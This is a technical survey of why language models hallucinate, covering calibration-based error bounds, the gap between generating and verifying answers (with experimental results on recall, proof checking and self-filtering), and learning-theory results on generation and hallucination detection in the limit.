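In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues treat miscounted letters as a modern case of the same problem. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter before it answers and correctly counts one D. Both models come from the same company, so they plausibly trained on similar data, which would mean that the data didn't cause the error. But the similarity is an assumption, and the paper doesn't compute opt(G) for either model.

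In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues suggest a similar cause for invented references, which the singleton rate can't explain: a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) applies the idea of limited storage to any rule that accepts or rejects statements, including the thresholded models of Kalai and colleagues. With a fixed amount of memory, a rule that is already as good as possible can accept fewer falsehoods only if it rejects more facts, and changing the threshold doesn't avoid this tradeoff.

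The paper's framework reproduces known limits on how small a filter, a compact data structure that stores a set of items approximately, can be. A filter that recognises every stored item and wrongly accepts 1% of a much larger set of other items needs at least about log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits per stored item. The first half of the proof by Kalai and colleagues connects this to generation by showing that a model whose classifier accepts 1% of all errors must generate errors at least 1% of the time.

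### Hard computation and bad data

Some questions have answers that follow from a rule but take too long to compute. The preprint gives the example of prompts of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a message scrambled with a secret key and the source always gives the right answer. If the cipher is secure, no efficient classifier can tell a correct decryption from a random message much better than chance.

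Kalai and colleagues measure any advantage over a coin by a number β, so that the misclassification rate is (1 − β)/2. A model whose classifier has an advantage of at most β gives wrong decryptions with probability at least

1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ

where M is the number of possible messages. With a million messages, a β of 0.01 and a δ of 0, the model is wrong at least 99% of the time. It could reply "I don't know", which counts as valid, but the source never does so. A model that always did would have a δ of 1, and the bound would disappear. Unlike the birthdays, the answers here are fully determined by the prompt and the key, so the difficulty comes from computation rather than from missing mentions.

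Training data can also contain falsehoods, which the theorem rules out by assumption. Kalai and colleagues give no formal result for this case but expect more errors. Their proof needs only a small change to cover it. If b includes only the valid text that the classifier rejects, the same lower bound holds, because any false text it rejects adds to the probability that a calibrated model must place below the threshold. But the bound doesn't include errors that the model copies from its training data. A model that exactly matches a source with 5% false text is wrong 5% of the time, but the bound may still be zero.

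They also suggest, again without a theorem, that models may err on questions unlike anything in the training data, such as "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A model that has mostly seen versions that compare a pound of feathers with a heavier weight of something else may get this one wrong.

### In what sense generation is harder

The preprint states that generating valid outputs is "in some sense harder" than classifying them. The theorem compares a model's output with one particular classifier built from the same model's probabilities. It therefore doesn't establish that a model which can't write true sentences about a subject could still judge them, or that a good classifier is always easier to build than a good generator.

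That classifier checks only whether the model would be likely enough to write a statement, not whether the statement is true. A chat model that reads a statement and replies "true" or "false" is a different classifier, and the theorem sets no limit on its mistakes. The same goes for a person with a register of births, who could classify all 36,500 statements in the worked example correctly even though the model would still err at a rate of 0.199.

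If that person used the register to discard the model's false statements, the remaining output would form a new distribution with no errors. The 20 unlearned birthdays would still be rare but would rise just above the threshold. The classifier built from this distribution would then be perfect, with a δ of 0. This is consistent with the theorem, since the combined system can both judge and generate.

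The Is-It-Valid test is easier than it sounds because it draws errors uniformly. Suppose a model has learned all 100 birthdays but gives a probability of 0.30 to one false date for a celebrity, and shares the other 0.70 equally among the true ones. Its classifier accepts every true birthday and only one of the 36,400 errors, so err_iiv is about 0.000014. δ is 0, because the accepted strings have a total probability of 1 under both the model and the source. The model passes the test almost perfectly, yet 30% of its output is false. People tend to see the errors to which a model gives high probability, and a uniform draw almost never includes them.

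This example supports the claim that generation is harder in one respect, since a model can do very well on the test and still generate badly. A low misclassification rate would therefore be no reason to trust a model.

The classifier makes the opposite mistake with rare valid strings, which it rejects. Suppose a source has 1,000 valid strings and 10,000 errors. One valid string makes up 95% of the text, and the other 999 share the remaining 5%, or about 0.00005 each. The threshold is 0.0001, so the classifier rejects all 999 even if the model matches the source exactly. The misclassification rate is then 0.025, though the model never generates an error. The term |V|/|E|, which is 0.1 here, accounts for these mistakes, as Horokh and Rizzo remark about perfect models in general. When valid strings are nearly as numerous as errors, this term is so large that the theorem gives no useful bound.

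For arbitrary facts, the argument doesn't strictly need the language of classification. The lower half of the proof shows that if real text often falls below the threshold, a calibrated model must put a matching amount of probability there, where most of the possible outputs are errors. The reduction is more useful for connecting different causes of error, such as missing facts, unsuitable models and hard computation, to causes of misclassification that researchers have studied for decades.

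In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, slides for a talk at Stanford, Haupt (2025) finds that the paper makes a good case that δ and |V|/|E| are small, but is less sure about its case for the remaining premise, that classification is hard. This objection is strongest outside the Arbitrary Facts model, because within it the difficulty follows from the assumption that each answer is chosen independently at random. For letter counts and references, Kalai and colleagues offer explanations and examples, but they don't measure err_iiv for any trained model. Artificial data would make that measurement possible. With invented biographies like those Miao and Kearns used, an experimenter could list every valid statement, count the errors and compare the model's misclassification rate with its output.

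## Is producing an answer always harder than checking one?

Researchers who write that generation is harder than verification usually make a simpler comparison than Kalai and colleagues do. They mean that a model is more often right when asked, for example, whether Paris is the capital of France than when asked to name the capital. They call this difference the generation-verification gap. If the gap is real, a model could remove some of its own hallucinations by checking its drafts, without any new source of facts.

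Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, divide such gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones.

### Recognising a fact and searching for a solution

A factual gap exists when a model recognises a fact that it cannot recall, much as a person may forget a name but pick it out of a list. Davidson and colleagues attribute this partly to statistics. A model needs only a decision boundary to separate true statements from false ones, and that boundary is generally easier to learn than the full distribution of questions and answers.

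Suppose a model has narrowed Ana's birthday to ten equally likely dates. If it has to name the date, it is right 10% of the time. If it has to check a date, it can accept those ten and reject all others. It always accepts the true date and wrongly accepts only 9 of the 364 false ones, or 2.5%. But this advantage depends on where the false dates come from. If they all come from the model's own ten candidates, it accepts them all and does no better than chance.

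The computational gap appears in search problems, such as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. To check a proposed trip through 20 towns, a program only has to confirm that the list contains each town once and that a road joins each town to the next. To find such a trip, it may have to search among about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. Some algorithms skip most of them, but nobody has found one that is fast on every large network. Davidson and colleagues write that solving many problems is provably harder than checking a solution. For problems of this kind, however, the proof would require P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

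*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning. A solver has to find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each step in a given chain is valid. The argument is informal and assumes that the checker can recognise a valid step.

An aesthetic gap exists when a model prefers better writing than it can produce. It has little bearing on false statements.

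### How a factual gap opens and closes

To control what the models had seen, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They stated each fact in ten differently worded sentences and fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The training text contained no questions. After each pass through it, they asked every model to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

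Checking consistently improved before recall. For a while, a model could verify facts well above chance but recall almost none of them. The gap shrank as training continued, but in the smallest Phi-4 model it never closed. The training loss could fall steadily the whole time, so developers can't detect the gap from the loss.

The checking test was lenient in one respect. According to the paper's appendix, false statements paired the invented cure with a real disease such as malaria, because there is no definite answer to whether an invented drug also cures some other invented disease. A model can reject the malaria claim using what it has already learned about malaria. It could then score well by accepting any pairing of familiar invented names, even if it hadn't learned which drug goes with which disease.

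Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' recall of the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models.

Changing a fact had a different effect. After every training sentence was rewritten to give a new answer, the models soon produced only that answer, but they still accepted the old one. The new text never stated that the old answer was false. Training on corrected text may therefore fix what a model writes but leave it unable to catch the old error when it checks a draft.

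### The gap in commercial models

Only the companies that make commercial models control their training data, so Davidson and colleagues used public records that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They asked each model for a figure, then asked whether the true figure was correct and whether an altered one was. The altered basketball scores were off by 1 to 10 points, which made this a much stricter test than the malaria question.

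With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor check the figures. With somewhat more, they could check figures that they couldn't produce, and with the most coverage they did both well. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking the model to check both claims would single out the right one about 70% of the time and the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither. (These figures treat the two verdicts as independent.)

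Averages over all three kinds of record seem to show a large gap for every model:

| Model | Produces the right figure | Accepts true figures | Rejects false figures | Average checking score | Checking score corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | below chance |
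| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 34% |

But random guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions and almost nothing when the task is to produce a share price. The last column corrects for this. If a model knew a fraction k of the figures and guessed at random on the rest, its checking score would be k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus 1. Apart from Nano, every model's corrected score is within four points of its score for producing the figure. So on average, these models check about as well as they would if they recognised only the figures they could produce and guessed on the rest.

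The gap is clearer where coverage is intermediate. For the basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gets 84% when checking a game's score, or 68% after the same correction, but 50% when producing it. Averaging results for partly known facts with those for facts the model knows well or not at all can hide a gap of this size.

Extra reasoning did not improve the models' recall, but it made them more likely to accept figures, including false ones. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it still produced 45% of the figures. It accepted more true figures (90%) but also slightly more false ones (39%, up from 36%). GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 57% of the false figures, up from 46%.

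### When many answers are right

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare choosing, checking and producing answers by asking whether a perfect solver of one task could also do another. By this test, choosing is easier than checking. A perfect checker can answer any multiple-choice question by checking each option, but a perfect chooser can't necessarily check a single answer, because it relies on one of its options being right.

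A model may be able to choose the right answer without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to choose from the options alone. It was right 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with ten options, where guessing would score 10%. The 54% that Ye and colleagues measured on four-option questions about once-seen entities may therefore overstate how many of those answers their model could produce.

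When a question has exactly one right answer, producing that answer is at least as hard as checking it. A system that always produces the right answer can check a proposed one by comparing it with its own. A system that can only check answers has to try candidates until it finds the right one, which may take an enormous number of attempts.

This argument fails when a question has many right answers, because a proposed answer can differ from the producer's and still be correct. Producing an answer also becomes easier. If a tenth of all candidates are right, a program that draws candidates at random and checks them finds a right one in ten attempts on average.

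In some cases producing an answer is easier than checking one. Drawing two networks with different structures is easy, since they can simply have different numbers of links. Checking whether two given networks differ in structure can be much harder, because a program may have to consider many ways of matching their points. But having many right answers doesn't always make a task hard to check. "Generate an odd number" has infinitely many right answers, and the last digit is enough to check any of them.

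Open-ended requests for facts resemble the network example. A model asked to write something true about Ana can state the one fact it remembers, but it would have to know far more to check any claim someone might make about her. Similarly, in the theory of generation in the limit, a learner may produce valid new strings without ever identifying the language they belong to.

Chandak and colleagues also compared the three tasks on MMLU-Pro and on competition mathematics. Open models did far better at choosing an answer than at checking or producing one, and their scores for checking and producing were close. But a model passed the checking test only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one, so the close scores don't mean that a single check was as hard as producing an answer. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, independently, would pass only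 about 60% of the questions.

### Learning to check without learning to produce

One might expect a model that has learned to recognise right answers to have become good at writing them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this need not happen. They study reward models, which score answers during post-training. Any language model can serve as one if we compare the probability it gives an answer after training with the probability it gave before:

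score = β × log(new probability / old probability)

where β is a fixed positive number. Razin and colleagues show that this score can put every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if training has raised the total probability of right answers by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β).

Suppose the right answers to a prompt have a total probability of one in a million, and training doubles the probability of each right answer while very slightly lowering that of each wrong one. Every right answer now has a positive score and every wrong answer a negative one, so the score separates them perfectly. But the model produces a right answer only once in 500,000 attempts. This is consistent with the Is-It-Valid bound because the bound's classifier uses only the model's current probabilities.

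Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of orderings of a network's points, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, it scored the true cycle higher 99.3% of the time. When asked to write a cycle itself, the same model never produced a correct one, even for networks in its training set. A reward model with a separate scoring layer, which did not have to generate anything, ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly.

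The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce one, but it tested rankings within pairs, which is easier than judging one ordering alone.

### Checking proofs

Checking a long mathematical proof requires following every step, and a step may be wrong in subtle ways. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps and found 58% correct. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

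Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. The best, GPT-5, scored 87% on individual steps, averaged over correct and incorrect ones. The weakest accepted nearly everything. Judging from its scores, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally also better at checking, which suggests that checking a proof takes some of the same skill as writing one.

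When the three models that wrote the solutions checked their own work, they nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verification is easier, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can match its own solve rate by accepting every step. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, a checker that accepts all ten judges six correctly. It exceeds the solve rate if it catches just one error without rejecting a correct step.

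These were leading models in 2025, and their scores are poor evidence of what later models can do. But the comparison is weak regardless of the models used.

### Lists and test programs

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured the gap between producing answers and checking them on tasks that required almost no outside knowledge. The researchers gave a model 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked it either to list all the words that fit the rule or to judge each word separately. They scored both tasks with F1, which falls when a model includes wrong words or omits right ones. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing and from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging.

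When the same models had to write the rule as a short program, they scored about 0.99. Writing one program that covered all the words was easier than judging the words one at a time, because the prompt already contained the rule. The models' low scores for listing words therefore don't come from failing to understand the rule.

Letting a model reason before it answered also closed the gap on this task. For GPT-5.1, the difference between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01. The 15 words were in the prompt, so the model could work through them. More reasoning did not improve recall of the share prices and basketball scores, which a model can't work out if it has forgotten them.

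Chen and colleagues found a larger gap in programming. The Qwen2.5 models judged whether programs were correct with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. But when the models wrote tests, only 19 to 42% of correct programs passed them. The models usually chose useful inputs and then miscalculated the expected outputs. Replacing the wrong outputs with those of a program known to be correct made many more of the tests usable.

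Only some of these failures resemble hallucination. A wrong expected output is a false statement, but a model can leave many correct words out of a list without stating anything false.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) points in the other direction. It proposes that models can generate impressive output without understanding it equally well, which would be unusual in a person. Its experiments with text and images support the hypothesis, though the results vary by task. Davidson and colleagues consider those tasks different in kind from recalling facts and say that nobody yet knows why the gap runs in opposite directions. The models in the 2023 paper are also several generations old.

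### Filtering a model's own drafts

A developer can use a gap in favour of checking by having a model write several drafts and discard the ones it rejects. Let g be the share of drafts that are right, a the probability that the check accepts a right draft, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted drafts that are right is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

This is higher than g whenever a is greater than b, provided some drafts are right and some are wrong. In GPT 5.4's results for basketball games from around 2013, g is 0.50, a is 0.80 and b is 0.12. Filtering would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 87%, and the program would discard 54% of its drafts.

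The calculation assumes that the model's own mistakes are as easy to reject as randomly altered scores, but they may be much harder. The model that has narrowed Ana's birthday to ten dates will write only those ten and accept them all, so a equals b and filtering changes nothing.

Davidson and colleagues define a measure for this use of checking but don't test it. They report that Song and colleagues did filter models' own samples and found no gap for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model had seen those facts often enough to close the gap. Another possible explanation is that the wrong answers came from the model itself.

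The proofs give mixed evidence on how well models check their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so those errors may have been subtler.

If a model's training data neither contains a fact nor points to it, checking can't favour the true answer. Whether the model accepts 5% or 95% of the dates proposed for a stranger's birthday, it is no more likely to accept the true date than any other, so the share of accepted dates that are right stays at 1 in 365.

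A model with no memory of a lottery draw may instead judge the numbers by guessing about the person asking, as some of the responses show. In one response, about a draw in 2002, the model accepted the numbers because statements in such prompts often match real records. In another, the model treated a very specific set of numbers as a likely fabrication meant to test it.

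## Can a learner that sees only true examples come to produce only true ones?

The bounds based on calibration and classification concern a model that reproduces the frequencies of a source. In another line of theory, which does not involve frequencies, a learner sees a sequence of only true examples. The question is whether it can reach a point after which everything it produces is both new and true.

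In this theory, a language is an infinite set of strings, and the valid strings are those in the target language. Integers can stand in for strings. Suppose the learner knows that the target is either Z, the set of all integers, or one of the sets L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, where Lₙ contains every integer from −n upward. L₃, for example, contains −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on. The learner doesn't know which of these sets is the target, and it sees the target's members one at a time.

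### Identifying the target

Mark Gold formulated the original problem as a game in 1967. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this game and then modifies it. An adversary picks a target from a list of candidate languages and shows the learner its members in any order, possibly with repeats, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the target in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, it always names the right one. The learner gets no feedback on its guesses, so it may succeed without detecting that it has.

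In the example with integers, the learner could name the set that starts at the smallest number seen so far (or L₀ if it has seen only positive numbers). If the target is L₃, its guess is right once −3 appears, but if the target is Z, its guess is always wrong. A learner that always names Z is right only when the target is Z.

No cleverer strategy works for every target. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3, and so on. The learner must eventually name L₀, because if the adversary continued like this forever, the target would be L₀. Once the learner names L₀, the adversary shows −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner names L₁. It then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is Z, but the learner has named a wrong set infinitely often.

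Gold proved that identification is impossible even for the regular languages, a simple family that machines with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify. The main danger is guessing too large a language, because true examples never contradict it. Angluin's condition therefore requires every language to have a tell-tale, a finite set of its members, not all of which belong to any smaller candidate inside it. A program must also be able to list each language's tell-tale.

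The tell-tale of L₃ is just the number −3, since every candidate that contains −3 contains all of L₃. Z has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member, and if that is −50, L₅₀ contains the whole set but not all of Z. If we removed Z from the list, a learner could identify all the remaining candidates.

### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep the adversary and the examples, but after each example the learner has to produce a string instead of naming a language. The learner generates in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces belongs to the target language and has not yet appeared among the examples.

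With the integers, this is easy because every candidate contains 0, 1, 2 and so on. A learner can always name a non-negative number larger than any it has seen. By doing so, it never makes an error and never has to find out which candidate is the target.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection that can be arranged in a numbered list. Examples include the collection of all regular languages and the collection of all context-free languages. Their algorithm only needs a way to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate language.

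Most collections don't have a safe set of strings that belong to every candidate. Suppose each candidate consists of all integers from some starting point upward, plus a finite number of strays. After seeing 3 and 7, the learner can't be certain of any other number, because both might be strays and the unbroken run might start at a million. It can still name one more than the largest number it has seen. Some of its first outputs may be false, but the examples eventually pass the starting point, and every later output is true. The learner never finds out when this happens. (Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a more general version, with arithmetic progressions and strays.)

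A natural general method is to go through the list in order and generate from the first candidate that fits the examples. This fails if a candidate that is too large comes first. If Z is first on the list and the target is L₁, the learner never moves on from Z and may keep generating numbers outside L₁, such as −10.

The theorem's algorithm avoids this by using what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step t, the learner considers the first t candidates, finds the last critical one and produces an unseen member of it. Suppose the list begins Z, L₃, L₁, L₀, L₂ and the target is L₁.

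| Step | New example | Last critical language | Could the output be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Z | yes, for example −10 |
| 2 | 5 | L₃ | yes, for example −2 |
| 3 | 6 | L₁ | no |
| 4 | 7 | L₀ | no |
| 5 | −1 | L₁ | no |

At step 4 the learner generates from a set that is too small, which is harmless because all its members are true. At step 5 the new example rules out L₀. L₂ also fits the examples, but it isn't critical because it doesn't lie inside L₁.

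The same reasoning works for any list. If a candidate listed before the target lacks some member of the target, the adversary must eventually show that member, which rules the candidate out. Once all such candidates have been ruled out, the target is critical and remains so. Any critical language further down the list must lie inside the target, so the last critical language is always safe.

No program can confirm in finite time that one infinite language lies inside another by testing strings one by one. The algorithm therefore compares candidates only on the first m strings and increases m until it finds an unseen string in the last candidate that still looks critical. As m grows, a candidate may turn out not to be critical, but at step t this can change the choice of candidate at most t − 1 times, so the search always ends.

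For a finite list of candidates, a fixed number of examples is enough for generation. Suppose the only candidates are L₀ and the set of all integers up to 5. They have six numbers in common, so after seven different examples only one of them still fits. If the candidates are L₀ and Z, the learner can generate from L₀ without seeing any examples. But no fixed number is enough to identify the target, because an adversary whose target is Z can show any number of examples before the first negative one.

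### Validity and breadth

The learner that always names a larger number never makes an error, but it never names a negative number. Suppose the smallest example so far is −3. The number −4 is false if the target is L₃ but true if the target is Z, so a learner must risk either producing a falsehood or missing a truth.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out a similar tension in their general algorithm. Early on it generates too broadly, which they compare to hallucination. Later it may generate from an ever smaller part of the target, which they compare to mode collapse (when a generative model produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data). They left open whether every successful algorithm has to give up breadth.

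Kalavasis and colleagues studied models trained on random draws from the target. A model has breadth if, with enough data, it becomes able to output every unseen string in the target, and it is consistent if it becomes unable to output anything outside the target. They showed that no model can achieve both for a collection that a learner can't identify, provided that a program can decide which strings the model is able to output. Most collections can't be identified, and models that predict the next token meet the condition.

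Suppose examples arrive one at a time and a model's possible outputs eventually match the target exactly. At step t, a learner could name the first candidate on its list that agrees with the model on the first t strings. Every wrong candidate before the target differs from it on some string, so the learner would eventually settle on the target. It would then have identified a language from a collection in which identification is impossible.

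A neural model that gives every string a nonzero probability has breadth by this definition, but it is trivially inconsistent because some of those strings are false. The theorem also shows that truncation can't solve the problem in general. Whatever rule a developer uses, for some targets the remaining strings never converge to exactly the true ones. But the theorem doesn't establish how often the model will produce a false string, or how likely the missing true ones are.

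Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a related result for a weaker kind of breadth they call exhaustive generation. Suppose the examples stop and the learner continues to generate forever. It may still make finitely many errors, but its outputs, together with the examples and everything it produced earlier, must cover the whole target.

Their proof uses almost the same collection of integers as the example here. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner, if it saw no more examples, would produce only finitely many numbers outside L₀. It then shows −1 and continues until the same is true of L₁, and so on. The target is Z, which always contains infinitely many numbers below the smallest example shown. But at the end of each stage, the learner would produce only finitely many of them. The earlier examples and outputs are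 also finite in number, so they can't include all the rest.

Exhaustive generation is sometimes possible when identification is not. Suppose the target is either all the integers or all the integers but one. No learner can identify the target, but a learner that ignores the examples and lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on will cover all of it with at most one error. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that exhaustive generation requires only a weaker form of Angluin's condition.

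Their impossibility results apply to every kind of generator, but only for particular collections. The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues covers every collection that a learner can't identify, provided that a program can determine the generator's possible outputs.

### How much of the target a learner can cover

These results concern what a learner could produce from the examples it has seen so far. It can cover more as further examples arrive. Suppose a learner mostly names large positive numbers, but names −(m + 1) once whenever −m becomes the smallest example so far. If the target is L₃, the learner's only error is −4, which it names when −3 appears. If the target is Z, it makes no errors and names infinitely many new negative numbers. The learner therefore generates in the limit for every candidate, with at most one error.

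The number of new strings a learner produces is a poor measure of breadth, because those strings may be spread thinly across the target. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei introduced a better measure, which *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* describes. The members of the target are listed in a fixed order, and the measure is the share of the first N that the learner ever produces. This share may fluctuate as N grows. Its lowest long-run level is called the lower density, and its highest is called the upper density.

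The output of the learner that names one more than the largest number seen can have a density of zero. Suppose the target is Z, the set of all integers, listed in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. The adversary alternates between powers of ten and this list, showing 10, 0, 100, −1, 1,000, 1 and so on. The learner names 11, 101, 1,001 and so on, which includes only two of the 2,001 integers from −1,000 to 1,000.

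Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that generates in the limit with a lower density of at least 1/2 for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner gets no credit for strings that the adversary shows first. An adversary can always show the earliest string in the order that neither side has used, so that each step gives one string to the adversary and at most one to the learner. (It must eventually show the learner's strings too, but it can do this rarely.)

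By this measure, validity and breadth conflict much less. A learner can cover half of the target with only finitely many errors, though it can't eventually match the target exactly.

### Errors that continue forever

Generation in the limit requires the learner to eventually stop making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* relaxes this requirement and measures the share of steps on which the learner fails to produce a new true string. A learner that fails at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on fails infinitely often, but it fails only a thousand times in the first million steps, and its long-run error rate is zero.

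For countable collections this does not affect whether generation is possible, because a learner can already succeed with finitely many errors. But the paper constructs an uncountable collection, one too large to list, for which a learner can reach an error rate of zero in the limit although it never stops making errors.

The collection is based on an infinite tree in which every node has two branches. The top node holds one string, each node in the second layer holds two, each in the third holds three, and so on. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path down from the top. Once the adversary shows a string from a node, every other string at that node must be true, so the learner can safely name one of them. It has to guess only when the adversary has just shown the last string at a node. The adversary can then take whichever branch the learner didn't choose, so the guess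 is always wrong.

The first m nodes along a path hold m(m + 1)/2 strings, so the adversary can use up at most 1,413 nodes in a million steps. The learner therefore fails on at most 0.14% of those steps, and this share falls towards zero as the game continues.

A similar tree forces an error rate above zero. In a simple case, every node holds four strings and has five branches. The learner can be right three times at each node but has to guess on the fourth. By then it has named at most four strings further down, so at least one branch contains none of them, and the adversary takes it. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 1/4. By varying these numbers, the paper constructs, for every rate above 0 and up to 1, a collection that a learner can generate at that rate but no lower.

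The learner can do even worse with other collections. If the target can be any infinite set of positive integers, the adversary can keep the learner from ever producing a new true number by always showing a number larger than any the learner has named so far.

Making more errors doesn't always let a learner cover more of the target. For any error rate above 0 and any lower density up to 1/2, the paper describes a collection that a learner can generate with those values. No learner can reduce the error rate for that collection, even by covering less of the target, or cover more of the target, even by making more errors.

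A learner could also keep its error rate low by repeating one true string that the adversary hasn't yet shown. The paper therefore considers learners that aren't allowed to repeat an output, and finds the same range of unavoidable error rates.

A path through the tree resembles a series of arbitrary facts in that nothing the learner has seen favours one branch over another, just as nothing in a model's training data may favour one date for a stranger's birthday. The error rate then depends on how many true statements each newly revealed fact makes available. These collections may still seem artificial, since any collection whose languages all have finite descriptions, such as grammars or computer programs, is countable.

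### Detecting errors

A learner can generate true strings without being able to tell whether a given string is true. If the smallest example it has seen is −3, it can keep naming larger numbers forever without error, but it can't tell whether −4 belongs to the target.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this difficulty is general. A detector sees true examples one by one, can examine a model's outputs, and must eventually settle on whether the model ever produces anything false. The paper shows that any method for detection can be turned into a method for identification, and vice versa. Detection from true examples alone is therefore impossible for most collections.

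A learner that has identified the target can detect hallucination by checking whether each of the model's outputs belongs to it. The integers illustrate why detection fails without identification. Suppose the model can output any integer, so that it hallucinates if the target is L₀, L₁ or any other Lₙ, but not if the target is Z. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports hallucination, which it must do in case the target is L₀. The adversary then shows −1, waits for the next report, and continues in this way. The target is then Z, and the detector has made infinitely many false reports.

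This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result of Kalai and colleagues, in which generating valid strings is at least as hard as classifying them. Their bound is informative only for a generator that roughly matches the source's frequencies. A learner in the limit doesn't have to match them, so it can avoid every doubtful string, whereas a detector has to judge whatever the model produces.

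Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection. Suppose every string eventually arrives with a correct label, true or false. A learner can then name the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. A candidate that is too large is now eventually ruled out, because it contains a string that will arrive labelled "false". In the example with integers, two labels can be enough. If −3 is true and −4 is false, the target is L₃.

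Kalavasis and colleagues show that false examples also make consistent generation with breadth possible for every countable collection. They suggest that post-training feedback that marks some of a model's outputs as wrong may therefore be crucial for reducing hallucination without mode collapse. That is plausible when one correction rules out many errors, as the label on −4 does. But facts such as birthdays are arbitrary, so correcting one person's gives no information about anyone else's. People can also label only a tiny share of what a model might write.

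### What the model leaves out

*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls this theory's perspective "assumption-free". The theory assumes nothing about frequencies, but it assumes that the learner knows a list of candidates that includes the target. The even integers aren't on the list in the example. If they were the target, a learner that named one more than the largest number seen would always be wrong. Such lists exist for grammars, but nobody has one for the true statements about the world.

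The basic model also has no probabilities, and a learner succeeds even if it confines itself to a narrow set of safe strings, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem doesn't contradict the calibration bound. They argue that generation doesn't fundamentally depend on regularities in real text, though they don't object to using them.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long success takes. An adversary can delay Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm for as long as it likes by choosing an awkward order of examples. Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm avoids this, because the number of different examples it needs depends on the target and the list but not on the order of the examples. It goes through the candidates that fit the examples and keeps a running set of the strings they have in common, skipping any candidate that would make this set finite. Its guarantee can't take effect until the number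 of different examples seen reaches the target's place on the list, so a target in the millionth place needs at least a million.

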